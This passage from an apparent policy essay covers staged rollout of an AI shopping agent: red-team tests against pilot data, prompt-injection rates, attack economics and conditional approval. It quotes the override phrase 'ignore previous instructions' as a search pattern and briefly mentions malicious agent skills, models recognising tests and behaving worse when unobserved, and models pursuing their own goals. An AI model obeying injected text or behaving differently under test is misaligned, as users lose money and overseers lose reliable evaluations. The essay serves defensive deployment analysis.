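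The other objection is that some people don't know they are in a test. For the first Penda study, an ethics committee accepted the clinics' general consent form, which covers research on patients' records, because Penda was introducing the tool in stages anyway. For the second, researchers obtained written consent from clinicians and patients, and told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians. An independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial.

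Software companies often run A/B tests without asking each user. Their best argument is that releasing an update to everybody is also an experiment on unaware people, but a larger one that teaches the company less. This is reasonable when testing the colour of a button, but much less convincing for an agent that can spend a user's money, because a bad result does more than briefly irritate the user.

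The shopping agent's developer should therefore ask for explicit consent before it randomly chooses who gets the agent first. It should explain that some people will have to wait, that it will measure both groups, and that anyone can leave without losing later access. It should also tell users that it will plant some wrong orders to see whether they notice. This warning may make users more careful for a while, so the first weeks of results will probably overstate how well the approval screen works.

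Consent from users doesn't cover everyone the agent affects. A friend who receives a misdirected message never agreed to the pilot, and neither did a small shop that receives a hundred mistaken orders. The developer can't ask all of them in advance, but it can label the agent's messages, give recipients a way to complain, and compensate people for the agent's mistakes.

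## Weighing attack tests against pilot data when they disagree

When the shopping agent's pilot ends, its developer has the attack test results and the records of 10,000 users. In this section, a result is clean if it met its threshold in the gate table and bad otherwise.

| Attack tests | Pilot | Likely explanation | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | The agent is ready for more users, or the testers were weak and the pilot was too small | Expand by one stage, with new attack tests |
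| Clean | Bad | The agent makes mistakes that need no attacker | Fix the fault and repeat the pilot |
| Bad | Clean | Criminals can't profit from the attack, or they haven't started trying | Withhold the power that the attack uses |
| Bad | Bad | The agent is unsafe with or without attackers | Stop and redesign |

The decision is fairly easy when attack tests and pilot data agree, but when they disagree, someone involved will want to give the reassuring result more weight than the worrying one.

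### Attacks succeed but the pilot is quiet

Suppose testers get the agent to pay a fraudster in 1% of their attempts, but no pilot user loses any money. The expected harm each day is

daily harm = users × attacks per user per day × share of attacks that succeed

The table compares the pilot with the full release, on the assumption that criminals attack each user a hundred times as often once the agent is popular.

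| | Pilot | Full release |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 10 million |
| Attacks per user per day | 0.0001 (one in 27 years) | 0.01 (one in 100 days) |
| Attacks per day | 1 | 100,000 |
| Share that succeed | 1% | 1% |
| Successful attacks per day | 0.01 | 1,000 |

Over 28 days, the developer should expect 0.28 successful attacks in the pilot, so there is a 76% chance (e^−0.28) of seeing none. At full release, 1,000 attacks a day would succeed against the same agent.

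That is about nine times the rule-of-three upper bound of 107 harmful actions a day after a clean pilot, because the harm rate in this example rises from 0.2 to 20 per million actions as more people attack. A larger pilot would solve this problem only if it were large enough to attract the attackers too.

### How attacks grow with the number of users

The attack rate assumed for the pilot is close to what researchers have measured on the web. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" and confirmed prompt injections on 9,676 pages, or about 1 in 124,000. If each of the pilot's 1.4 million actions opened a random page, the agent would open about 11 of these pages in 28 days, compared with 28 attacks in the example. Many of the injections were not attempts at theft, and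 the most common template told the AI to return random numbers. But the search covered no emails, and it would have missed unusual wording.

A success rate of 1% is also plausible. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time. That rate was for smaller models reading plain text, and it fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure.

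The hundredfold increase is the least certain number in the table, though there are good theoretical reasons to expect some increase. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) models two competing platforms and the users and hackers who choose between them. In the model, hackers target a platform more as its market share grows, regardless of its security. Better security also attracts users, so an agent that does very well in attack tests could become a bigger target.

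In 2008, the security researcher Adam O'Donnell used a model to estimate when criminals would find Apple's Macs worth attacking. According to Computerwoche's *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, he put the threshold at a market share of about 16%, assuming that antivirus software stopped 80% of attacks on Windows PCs. A simple calculation gives nearly the same result. If Macs have a share m and no antivirus software, an attack on Macs reaches m of all computers and an attack on PCs reaches 0.2 × (1 − m). These are equal when m is one-sixth. Better protection for PCs lowers that threshold, so an agent may attract criminals at a smaller market share if its competitors become harder to attack.

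Attackers also take time to start targeting a new system, so a 28-day pilot may end before they begin. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, the computer scientist Stefan Savage describes writing malware for a new system as an investment in new skills and software. Allodi, Massacci and Williams similarly conclude in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, based on two million attack signatures, that mass attackers are slow to exploit new weaknesses because developing an attack takes a lot of initial effort.

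Evidence is mixed on how fast attacks are increasing. Google scanned archived web pages and found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, a hundredfold increase would take about four years. Most of these injections looked like experiments or pranks, though Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more valuable targets.

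Criminals can move much faster against a particular product. OpenClaw is an agent that users extend with add-ons called skills. Security researchers began auditing its main marketplace in late January 2026, and by 5 February they had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The skills stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallet data. Anyone with a text file and an account more than a week old could publish one. A developer whose agent accepts material from strangers with so few checks should not count on four years of gradual growth.

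### Attacks that don't pay

The best argument for trusting a pilot that saw few or no attacks is that many attacks that work in a test would lose the attacker money in real life. Herley (2016) points out in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that two billion internet users can't each have a determined personal attacker, because there are far too few attackers. Criminals who want money need an attack that earns more on average than it costs, including the cost of finding suitable victims. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out a million dogs' names would cost far more than they are worth.

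Suppose a criminal spends $5,000 developing an attack email for the shopping agent and sends it to a million inboxes chosen at random from 100 million. The attack works on 1% of the agents that read it, even with the approval screen, and each success brings in $50, the agent's spending limit.

profit = emails × share of inboxes with the agent × share that succeed × gain − cost

During the pilot, one inbox in 10,000 has the agent. A criminal who spends $5,000 to email a million inboxes reaches 100 agents, robs one user of $50 and loses $4,950. At full release, one inbox in ten has the agent, and the same attack makes a profit of $45,000. The attack breaks even when the agent has 1 million users.

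In the gate table, the agent passes the attack's break-even point when it grows from 360,000 users to 2.16 million. The records from all the smaller stages would come from a period when this attack was not worth trying, so adding them together would not help. A low spending limit reduces the number of attacks as well as the loss from each one. If the developer raised the limit to $500, the attack would break even at 100,000 users.

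Herley's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that every successful test attack will become a crime, but it does little to justify trusting a small pilot. AI may also weaken the argument. Herley considers scams that need individual research or conversation too laborious to use on millions of people, but Google reports that criminals have begun automating such work with agents. Herley adds that stolen bank passwords are hard to turn into money because banks can reverse most transfers, but an agent with a wallet could do part of the conversion for the thief.

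The developer can learn more from a pilot with no successful attacks by counting the attempts. If users received 28 attacks and none worked, the developer should expect the same result from an agent that falls for 1% of attacks. If they received 3,000 and none worked, the success rate is probably below 0.1%, at least for the kinds of attack that criminals are using now. To count attempts, the developer would need users' consent to search a sample of the emails and pages that the agent read.

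When attack tests go badly but the pilot reveals few problems, the developer should withhold the capability that the attack uses, but need not withhold the whole agent. Anthropic did something similar in its Claude for Chrome pilot when it blocked the agent from financial sites. A developer that wants to keep the capability switched on should have to show that attackers would lose money using the attack at full release. OpenAI defended launching dots with known weaknesses by saying that exploiting them took a lot of preparation, but this leaves out what a criminal could earn from millions of users.

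### Attacks fail but ordinary users are harmed

Suppose every attack fails, but the pilot records 120 wrong orders. The gate allows 83, and an agent with an error rate exactly at the ceiling would produce 120 or more only about 3% of the time. Seventy of the mistakes have the same cause. Some shops show a subscription price next to the single-purchase price, and the agent picks the subscription because it looks cheaper.

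Good results on attack tests do not rebut a failure seen in pilot data, because the tests measure something else. Williams and colleagues argue more generally for observational data on the grounds that hostile prompts cover too few of the things people do, come from a deliberately distorted selection, and can often be detected as tests by models. Their best example of a failure that ordinary use revealed and no existing test checked for is calculator hacking, in which ChatGPT used its browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The release checks for the GPT-4o update that flattered users also had no test for that fault.

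Attack testers tend to miss such failures because of how they think about risk. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who design or evaluate sets of hostile prompts. The interviewees' ideas of risk often left out the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular user. The researchers trace this to red teaming's origins in military exercises and computer security, where harm comes from an enemy. A tester looking for an enemy is unlikely to consider a parent who wants one packet of nappies but ends up with a fortnightly order.

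The team that built the agent might reply that people also sign up for subscriptions by mistake when they shop for themselves. If the pilot has a comparison group, the developer can check how often that happens. Even if people make just as many mistakes, the developer should keep the old ceiling for this decision and set a new one for the next pilot. Otherwise, it could excuse any bad result after the fact.

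The bad pilot should also make the developer less confident in the clean attack tests. A dishonest shop could design its page to trigger the subscription mistake without hiding any instructions there. If the testers were supposed to look for ways to make the agent overspend, they missed one that 70 ordinary users ran into by accident. The developer should give the testers the pilot's failures and ask them to turn each one into an attack.

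Williams and colleagues' point about models recognising tests mostly weakens the evidence from clean results, since a successful attack is still worrying even if the agent suspected a test. There are exceptions, because a model may also behave worse if it believes that no real people can get hurt, as Mythos 5 seems to have done in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests.

### What success rates can't be used for

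Some researchers object to treating attack success rates as measurements at all. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares these rates with survival rates in a drug trial. If 65% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years and 40% of patients on the old one were alive after three, the figures wouldn't show that the new drug was better, because they cover different periods. Comparisons of AI attack results often have the same kind of flaw, for example when one rate comes from a single attempt per target and another from the best of many attempts.

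Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a fair comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, with the same kinds of attack, resources and definition of success. The tests must also measure those quantities, which they don't if the automatic scorer is often wrong.

A poor scorer can reverse the ranking of two models. When Wan and colleagues compared scorers, one scored Llama-3 as safer than Llama-2 and another scored it as less safe, while a human judge found little difference.

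This objection is a serious problem for the daily harm formula. The 1% should be the success rate of criminals' attacks, but the developer only knows the success rate of its testers' attacks. If the true rate were anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the full release would have between 100 and 10,000 successful attacks a day. The formula is good enough to show that a pilot with few or no incidents proves little, but not that an agent is under a ceiling.

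The objection is much weaker when attack tests are used as grounds for stopping a release. Chouldechova and colleagues note that people traditionally used red teaming to find a system's weaknesses, which doesn't require estimating a rate. As Kaur points out, a failure that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of the harm, though a test that finds no failures can't rule out that capability.

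Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that attack tests also rarely have a baseline. They focus on people who use AI to do harm. Testers usually stop once the model produces something dangerous, without checking whether a person could have done as much with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues propose dividing what people achieve with the AI by what they achieve without it, using safe substitute tasks where the real ones would be unethical.

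The same idea applies to attacks on an agent's users. The developer could send its test scams to consenting volunteers who shop for themselves, with no real money at risk. If 3% of the volunteers paid and 1% of agents did, the scams would be a third as likely to work on an agent as on a volunteer. A 1% success rate would still be a weakness, but using an agent would be safer than shopping without one, at least for those scams.

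### Harms that neither kind of evidence can measure

The fraud ceiling is 10 cases a month. If the agent faces 100,000 attacks a day, it can fall for no more than 1 in 280,000 without exceeding that ceiling. To show this by the rule of three, the developer would have to run about 840,000 independent attacks and see none succeed, which is no more realistic than a pilot with 3 million users. The ceiling for a mass theft from inboxes is even stricter.

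Supporters of observational data accept this limit. Williams and colleagues say that a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million (the chance is about 10%). They call for other methods for such risks, especially when a new capability creates dangers that old conversations would not reveal.

One alternative is to extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small sample, since a pilot can miss rare dangerous requests. If one request in 10 million is dangerous, the agent has a 13% chance of meeting one during the pilot and an over 99% chance on the first day of full release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to produce harm, then uses the statistics of extreme values to predict that likelihood for the worst query in a larger set. Angell and colleagues used a similar method on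 7,725 reworded harmful requests and reliably predicted from 30% of them how bad the worst of the rest would be.

The 2025 paper tested sets up to 1,000 times larger than the sample, and the shopping agent will grow by the same factor. But the paper did not study changes in the mix of queries, and Angell and colleagues split their requests at random, so their mix stayed the same too. A wave of new attacks would change the mix, so these methods could help the developer forecast rare accidents but not how often criminals will attack.

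Developers also shouldn't learn about some harms by letting them happen. A developer can refund 120 wrong orders and treat them as data, but it can't do that with the medical letters of 100,000 people. For harms this rare, Kaur argues that developers should require a different kind of evidence instead of larger test sets.

Limits on the agent's powers can provide it. In Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security firm Forcepoint says that an AI that can only summarise web pages is low-risk, while one that can send emails or make payments is "a high-impact target". To test a limit, the developer can assume that an attack has already worked and replace the model with a script that tries to do as much damage as possible, such as sending every attachment in 1,000 test inboxes to a stranger. If ordinary software outside the model blocks every attempt,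 it no longer matters much how often attackers can fool the model. The limit could still have bugs, but engineers can inspect and test a few hundred lines of code far more thoroughly than a model.

Some dangers arise before any of these gates. METR, a research organisation that assesses AI risks, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that spies could steal a powerful model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals while working inside the company. Testing just before public release is too late for all three. METR still considers such tests probably necessary, but its *June 2026 progress report* describes regular assessments of a whole company as "much more promising" for the risk from models' own goals.

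This objection applies mainly to companies that train the most capable models. If the shopping agent's developer rents its model from one of them, it has no model of its own that could be stolen. But the developer should still take seriously the idea that staff use is already deployment. An agent that reads employees' email can leak customers' data on its first day, so the gate table requires attack tests before the staff stage.

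### A rule for combining them

These arguments lead to a working rule with four parts:

1. Either kind of evidence can block an expansion, and a clean result of one kind can't cancel a bad result of the other.
2. If testers can reproduce an attack that causes a tier C harm, the power it uses stays off until the developer fixes the weakness, limits the power, or shows that the attack would not pay at the size of the next stage.
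3. Pilot data set the rate for accidents. For attacks, the developer multiplies the success rate in tests by the attack rate it expects at the next stage, and repeats the calculation with attacks ten and a hundred times as common as in the pilot.
4. If a ceiling is too low for either kind of evidence to check, the power stays off unless a limit outside the model would keep the damage tolerable even with an attacker in full control of the agent.

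The third part is the weakest because it depends on a forecast of what criminals will do. It is still better than using the pilot's attack rate, because that assumes criminals will do nothing new.

### When the rule blocks a helpful agent

Suppose 10,000 of the developer's 10 million customers lose money to online fraud each month when they shop for themselves. The agent would cut this to 5,000 because it is good at spotting fake shops. But testers have found an attack that makes the agent pay a fraudster, and nobody can fix the weakness it exploits. The developer expects the attack to add 1,000 victims a month at full release, for a total of 6,000.

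The rule blocks payments because the attack is reproducible and profitable, and 1,000 cases a month is a hundred times the ceiling. But by the developer's own figures, each month of delay leaves 4,000 more people defrauded than going ahead would. Those people are easy to overlook because nobody will blame the agent for a fraud it could have prevented.

Even so, starting with the block seems right. The estimate of 5,000 fewer victims is based on observations of existing fraud, while the estimate of 1,000 new victims is a guess about attacks that have barely begun. If that guess is more than five times too low, the agent does more harm than good, and in the earlier example, attacks became a hundred times as common. The developer can also keep much of the benefit by letting the agent warn people about fake shops while they make the payments themselves.

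That compromise is hardest on people who can't easily pay on their own, such as a blind customer whose bank's website works badly with a screen reader. They lose the feature that makes the agent useful to them, to prevent fraud that the company could refund. The developer could reasonably replace the fixed ceiling with one that counts fraud prevented as well as fraud caused, provided that it makes the change before the next stage, refunds every victim and caps the total that agents can pay to any new merchant in a day. It should not make the same exception for leaked medical letters, because a refund can't undo the leak.

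## Deciding whether to expand, wait or expand with conditions

After an agent passes its attack tests and its pilot, the developer may still be unsure whether more people would be better off with it. The developer can then expand the rollout, gather more evidence first, or expand while gathering it. Health services face the same choice when a company offers them a promising medicine after one or two small trials.

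### The four decisions

*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out four decisions that a health service can make. The last column of the table shows how they apply to the shopping agent, whose developer can decide on each power separately.

| Decision | Who gets the treatment | Example for the shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | All suitable patients | Everyone can use it to compare prices |
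| Approve with research | All suitable patients, while a study continues | The next 300,000 users can buy things with it, while the developer compares them with people still waiting |
| Only in research | Patients who take part in a study | Only pilot users can let it send messages |
| Reject | Nobody | Nobody can let it send medical letters unchecked |

Claxton and colleagues first ask whether the treatment is likely to be *cost-effective*. A health service has a limited budget, so paying for one treatment means doing less for other patients. A treatment is cost-effective if it produces more health than the same money would produce elsewhere. The equivalent question for an agent is whether its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and costs.

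A treatment must pass this test to be approved outright, but passing is not enough. Claxton and colleagues ask six more questions:

1. Would approval commit costs that nobody could recover later?
2. Does more research seem worthwhile?
3. Could researchers still do it after approval or, if the treatment doesn't look cost-effective, without approval?
4. Will other uncertainties, such as the future price, resolve with time?
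5. Are the benefits of the research greater than its costs?
6. Are the benefits of approval greater than what it would sacrifice?

Suppose the shopping agent looks beneficial but the evidence is thin. If a good study can continue after the release, the developer can usually approve the release on the condition that the research continues. But releasing the agent makes some studies impossible. Patients may refuse to join a randomised trial of a drug they can get anyway, and an agent that everyone has leaves no comparison group. The developer then has to weigh what current users gain from early access against what future users lose if nobody ever does the study. If future users would lose more, the agent should stay in research.

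The fourth question matters more for agents than for most medicines. If the developer will replace the agent's model in two months, a six-month study will report on a product that nobody uses any more.

Costs that nobody can recover make waiting more attractive. If a hospital buys a scanner that lasts ten years and the health service withdraws its approval after two, most of the money is wasted. Claxton and colleagues therefore sometimes recommend "only in research" for a treatment that looks cost-effective, even when the study could continue after approval. The health service can still approve the treatment later, but it can't get the money back. Many of an agent's costs are easier to recover, since the developer can switch it off and refund a wrong order, but the developer can't undo the leak of a medical letter.

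Claxton and colleagues would approve a treatment that looks like poor value in one situation, when some evidence, such as the rate of a rare side effect, can come only from wide use and is worth more than the losses from using the treatment in the meantime. Agent developers should be wary of this argument. Nearly every rare harm is easiest to measure in wide use, so a developer could use the argument to justify almost any release.

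### What more evidence is worth

The *value of information* is how much a decision is expected to improve if the decision-maker gathers more evidence first. Its upper limit is the *expected value of perfect information*:

expected value of perfect information = expected value if the truth were known before deciding − expected value of the best decision available now

Suppose the shopping agent's developer is deciding about the next 12 months. The developer thinks there is a 95% chance that the agent is good and worth $10 million a month, and a 5% chance that it is bad and costs $150 million a month. These figures include gains and losses to everyone, not only the company.

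| Plan | Calculation, in millions of dollars | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Never expand | 0 | $0 |
| Expand now and never correct a mistake | 12 × (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 150) | $24 million |
| Wait three months, learn the truth, expand only if the agent is good | 9 × 0.95 × 10 | $85.5 million |
| Expand now and withdraw after one month if the agent is bad | 12 × 0.95 × 10 − 1 × 0.05 × 150 | $106.5 million |
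| Know the truth today | 12 × 0.95 × 10 | $114 million |

If the developer can't correct a mistake, its best choice without more evidence is to expand, which is worth $24 million. Perfect information would raise that to $114 million, a gain of $90 million. Learning the truth three months late would still be worth $61.5 million, because the developer would avoid a 5% chance of losing $1.8 billion.

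If the developer can spot a bad agent and withdraw it within a month, perfect information before the release is worth $7.5 million ($114 million − $106.5 million), but waiting a month for it would cost $9.5 million in lost benefits. So the case for waiting depends more on how quickly the developer would notice a mistake, and whether it could undo the mistake, than on the developer's uncertainty.

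Real studies are imperfect, so Srivastava uses the value of perfect information only as an upper limit and calculates separately what a particular pilot could teach. For example, suppose a one-month study would catch 80% of bad agents but wrongly fail 10% of good ones. If the developer expands only after a pass and can't correct a mistake later, the expected value is

11 × (0.95 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 150) = $77.6 million

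The study is therefore worth $53.6 million more than expanding at once without correction, before subtracting the cost of running it. A study's value also depends on what it measures. Srivastava assigns no value to a silent trial as evidence of an agent's benefits, though such a trial may be worth running to measure errors.

### When waiting wins

The best plan in the table depends on withdrawing a bad agent after one month. Each extra month costs another $7.5 million on average (0.05 × $150 million), so the value of expanding now is

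value = $114 million − $7.5 million × months until withdrawal

Expanding is worth $91.5 million if withdrawal takes three months and $84 million if it takes four. It is worth more than waiting only if withdrawal takes less than 3.8 months. A developer would probably notice a surge in wrong orders well before then, but might not notice that the agent was slowly teaching people to overspend.

The example also assumes that the harm stops when the developer withdraws the agent. But a bad agent could do all its damage at once, for example by leaking millions of private messages. If that damage came to more than $570 million, waiting three months would be better even if the developer withdrew the agent the next day, because a 5% chance of that loss outweighs the $28.5 million in benefits lost by waiting.

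The 5% is also a guess, and the agent's builders may guess too low. If a bad agent would be withdrawn after one month, waiting is better when the chance that the agent is bad is above one in six.

A smaller expansion is often a good compromise. Suppose the developer gives the agent to a tenth of the users for one month and then to everyone if it is good. If the developer learns whether the agent is good just as quickly from the smaller group, this plan is worth $104.7 million, only $1.8 million less than expanding to everyone at once. But a bad agent would cost $15 million before withdrawal instead of $150 million. If learning this took two months with the smaller group, the plan would still be worth $95.4 million. Like any pilot, though, it would teach the developer little about criminals who wait for the full release.

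In all these sums, benefits to some people can cancel harms to others. Srivastava rules this out by requiring an expansion to pass separate tests for risk and value, so a large projected benefit can't make up for an unacceptable loss. That approach seems right for agents too. The developer should use the value of information to choose between plans that stay within its ceilings for harm, not to justify exceeding them.

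### Who bears the cost of delay

Delay harms people, although they are hard to identify. If the shopping agent saves each user an hour a month, 10 million people lose a total of 30 million hours in a three-month delay. In medicine, a person with advanced cancer may die before a trial ends. The main US scheme for approving drugs on early evidence has brought important ones to patients about three years sooner, according to Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*.

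The case for expanding quickly is weaker for a shopping agent. Each user loses only three hours by waiting and can go on shopping as before. NICE, which appraises treatments for England's health service, reserves its early route for technologies that could meet a serious unmet need, and most people don't have such a need for help with shopping. The case is stronger for an agent that lets disabled people manage their own affairs, and the developer could give them access first.

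Expanding too early tends to cause more concentrated harm than waiting too long. In the example, a good agent's benefit of $10 million a month is $1 for each of 10 million users, while a bad agent's $150 million in harm might be 30,000 people losing $5,000 each. Some victims, such as the patient whose medical letter the agent sent to a stranger, may never have used the agent and so had nothing to gain from an early release.

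*NICE's early value assessment* (Lovell, Barnish and colleagues, 2025) describes how the timing of a decision shifts risk between groups. If a health service waits for firm evidence before adopting a product, the company bears the financial risk, and patients miss out if the product works. If the service adopts it early, much of the risk passes to patients, including those whose treatment is delayed because the money was spent on the product. Lovell and colleagues, who assess products for NICE, add that a low-risk product with many users may carry as much total risk as a high-risk product with few.

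An agent's developer loses revenue when it delays expansion but bears only part of the harm when it expands too fast. It will therefore tend to favor speed too much unless it has to compensate the people it harms, including those who aren't its customers. Its safety team may be too cautious, since people will blame the team for a fraud but not for 30 million hours lost to delay.

### Conditional adoption in medicine

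A health service can give patients access to a technology before the evidence is complete, on condition that somebody completes the missing studies. Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, calls this *coverage with evidence development*. Under this policy, it pays for a promising treatment only if patients receive it as part of an approved study or data collection. CMS's *Coverage with Evidence Development* (2024), guidance from the agency that runs Medicare, asks for a schedule of milestones, a threshold for success agreed in advance, and published results within 12 months of the study's main completion date.

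NICE began a similar scheme for devices and software in 2022, first called early value assessment and now early-use guidance. According to NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee can recommend using a technology while the company gathers evidence, ask for more research before the health service pays for it, or advise against using it. To get the first recommendation, a technology must have "plausible potential" to meet the need and offer value for money, and its risks must be manageable. NICE wants greater confidence if adoption would involve large, unrecoverable costs. The company normally has three years to resolve the most important uncertainties.

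This route has become common. In the year to June 2026, NICE assessed 89 technologies this way and recommended 41 for use while the companies gathered evidence (Wong and McArthur, *Learning While Using*, 2026).

### How often the evidence arrived

US approvals of cancer drugs provide the longest record. Under *accelerated approval*, the Food and Drug Administration lets a company sell a drug based on a surrogate measure, such as tumour shrinkage, if the company then runs a trial to confirm the benefit. Tibau and colleagues followed 166 of these approvals, granted between 1992 and 2022, until August 2024. By then, the agency had converted 102 to regular approval, after a median of 3.1 years. Another 30 had been withdrawn, after a median of 3.8 years. A quarter of the withdrawn approvals had lasted at least 7.9 years. The other 34 approvals were unresolved.

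Among the decided cases, 23% ended in withdrawal, well above the one-in-six chance at which waiting becomes the better plan in the example. The comparison is loose, because an ineffective drug doesn't necessarily do fifteen times as much harm as a good one does good. The time to withdrawal is more worrying, because the typical withdrawn cancer approval lasted 3.8 years, while the developer in the example has 3.8 months to withdraw a bad agent before waiting becomes the better plan.

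Starting the follow-up study early seems to help. When the confirming trial was already under way at first approval, conversion took a median of 2.8 years, and 5.6 years otherwise. Part of that gap is the head start, and companies with better drugs may also have been more willing to start early. Drugs that turned out to have a large benefit took 2.3 years and the rest took 3.9, so Tibau and colleagues treat a late study as a warning sign about the drug.

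The conditions NICE has imposed on medicines have a poorer record. Pijeira Perez and Hughes (2025), in *Pharmaceutical Technologies Conditionally Approved*, examined 54 conditional recommendations from NICE's main appraisal programme. Companies had returned with more evidence in only 16 cases and had fully supplied what NICE asked for in only six. Most of the evidence they submitted had a serious, high, moderate or unclear risk of bias.

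Companies also seem more likely to return with evidence when access depends on it. They did so for nine of the 13 medicines that NICE had restricted to research, but for only seven of the 41 that patients could get while research continued. Studies of some of the 41 had probably not had time to finish, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, a company already selling a product has little to gain from a study that might end its sales.

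Medicare's studies have often taken a long time too. Janda, Moneer and colleagues (2025) found in *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* that by July 2023, 32 of 116 approved studies were complete and 57 had reported any results. The studies had still produced 556 publications, many of them cited in clinical guidelines, so the research requirement did produce useful evidence, though it less often led to a decision about coverage. *Real-world evidence for coverage determination of treatments for rare diseases* cites a study of 26 Medicare schemes that had lasted between one and 16 years. Medicare had lifted the research requirement in three of them and withdrawn coverage in two.

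It is too early to judge NICE's newer scheme by its results. When Lovell and colleagues wrote in 2025, no product had completed its evidence collection, and they expected the first reassessments in 2026. They feared the scheme would repeat the problems with medicines because it had no agreed standard for data quality and no clear penalty for poor data beyond a greater risk of rejection. *Adoption and Evidence Generation in NICE Early Value Assessments (EVA) for Medtech* (Heptinstall, Wakhungu and Adkins, 2025) reviews assessments up to May 2025 and reports that 18% of the technologies were later withdrawn. Some of these may not have failed, because companies can also withdraw voluntarily.

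*Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch scheme that pays for such medicines while data are collected. Before patients get access, everyone involved must sign an agreement containing an exit strategy and a plan for ending payment. The scheme pays only for patients who take part in data collection, and an independent institute analyses the results. It has considered only six medicines since 2019, so there is little evidence yet on whether the exit plans work.

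One of those medicines, the muscular dystrophy drug ataluren, shows that withdrawal can be slow even when the experts are consistent. The European Medicines Agency's scientific committee gave four negative opinions on it between September 2023 and October 2024. The European Commission ended the drug's authorisation in March 2025, 18 months after the first opinion, and the Dutch scheme stopped covering it the next month.

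Unlike drug companies, developers of agents can collect much of their data automatically and switch off a product centrally, so a review can take weeks instead of years. But they have the same incentive to delay a follow-up study once the product is selling well. Withdrawing an agent also becomes harder as people come to rely on it and shops redesign their checkouts for it.

### Conditions for the shopping agent

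Suppose the developer wants to expand from 60,000 users to 360,000. The 60,000 current users have met the gate's thresholds, but it is still unclear whether the agent saves people time and whether they will keep checking their orders. The developer could expand on these conditions:

1. Before the expansion, it lists the uncertainties it must resolve and sets a threshold for each. For misdirected messages, the ceiling of 1 in 10,000 user-months would allow 36 on average, so the developer must see no more than 25 in 28 days to be 95% confident that the rate is below it.
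2. The comparison with people who are still waiting starts before the first new user gets access. The developer records how long both groups spend on shopping beforehand.
3. The review takes place on day 42. This allows 28 days of use and another 14 for misdirected messages to come to light.
4. Permission to serve the extra 300,000 users expires on day 56 unless the developer has shown that the agent met every threshold.
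5. The agent returns to 60,000 users immediately if it crosses a stopping line (recalculated for the larger group), or if the developer stops collecting the promised data.
6. The developer writes and rehearses an exit plan covering unfinished orders, saved passwords and notice to users. It also sets aside $5.4 million for compensation, which is what a bad month would cost if losses were $15 per user, as in the example.

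The fourth condition reverses the usual arrangement in medicine, where a product generally stays available until somebody decides to withdraw it. With an expiry date, the developer suffers if the evidence is late. The drawback is that 300,000 people could lose a useful agent because of an unfinished report. To reduce that risk, the conditions could allow one 14-day extension if all the data are in and only the analysis is missing. The extension should not apply if data are missing, because then nobody knows whether the agent is safe.

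Under the fifth condition, missing evidence is as serious as bad evidence. This has a precedent in NICE (2025), which can withdraw a recommendation if the company isn't gathering evidence or if its study won't resolve the essential uncertainties. NICE checks after six months, 12 months and then every year, but an agent that takes millions of actions a day needs a check at least every week.

The developer could also copy the Dutch rule and let people make purchases through the agent only if they agree to share what happened to their orders. This would make the data more complete, but it would exclude people who value their privacy, and they may use the agent differently from others. A better version would require everyone to share basic records of errors and refunds, and ask only a random sample for details of their shopping.

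These conditions suit harms that the developer can detect within weeks and put right with money. If a power would let an agent leak thousands of medical letters in an afternoon, the damage could be done before the review on day 42, so that power should stay in sealed tests until the developer has a limit that would contain the damage.

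## Who sets the bar and who checks it

Conditions like these work only if somebody enforces them, and in most rollouts the enforcer works for the developer. An outsider judging the enforcer would want to know whether they published their threshold beforehand, what evidence they require, whether that evidence is specifically about wider access, and who else can check the result.

### Gates inside the laboratories

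AI companies sometimes hold back a product because it failed a safety test. The day before OpenAI launched dots, it delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and launched dots on the older GPT-6 Astra. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the newer model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company had to balance that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

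The gate worked, but outsiders learned very little about it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Fazl Barez of Oxford University, who welcomed the delay but noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may leave the underlying fault in place. Developers should therefore keep some tests out of training and use them to check whether the fault is gone.

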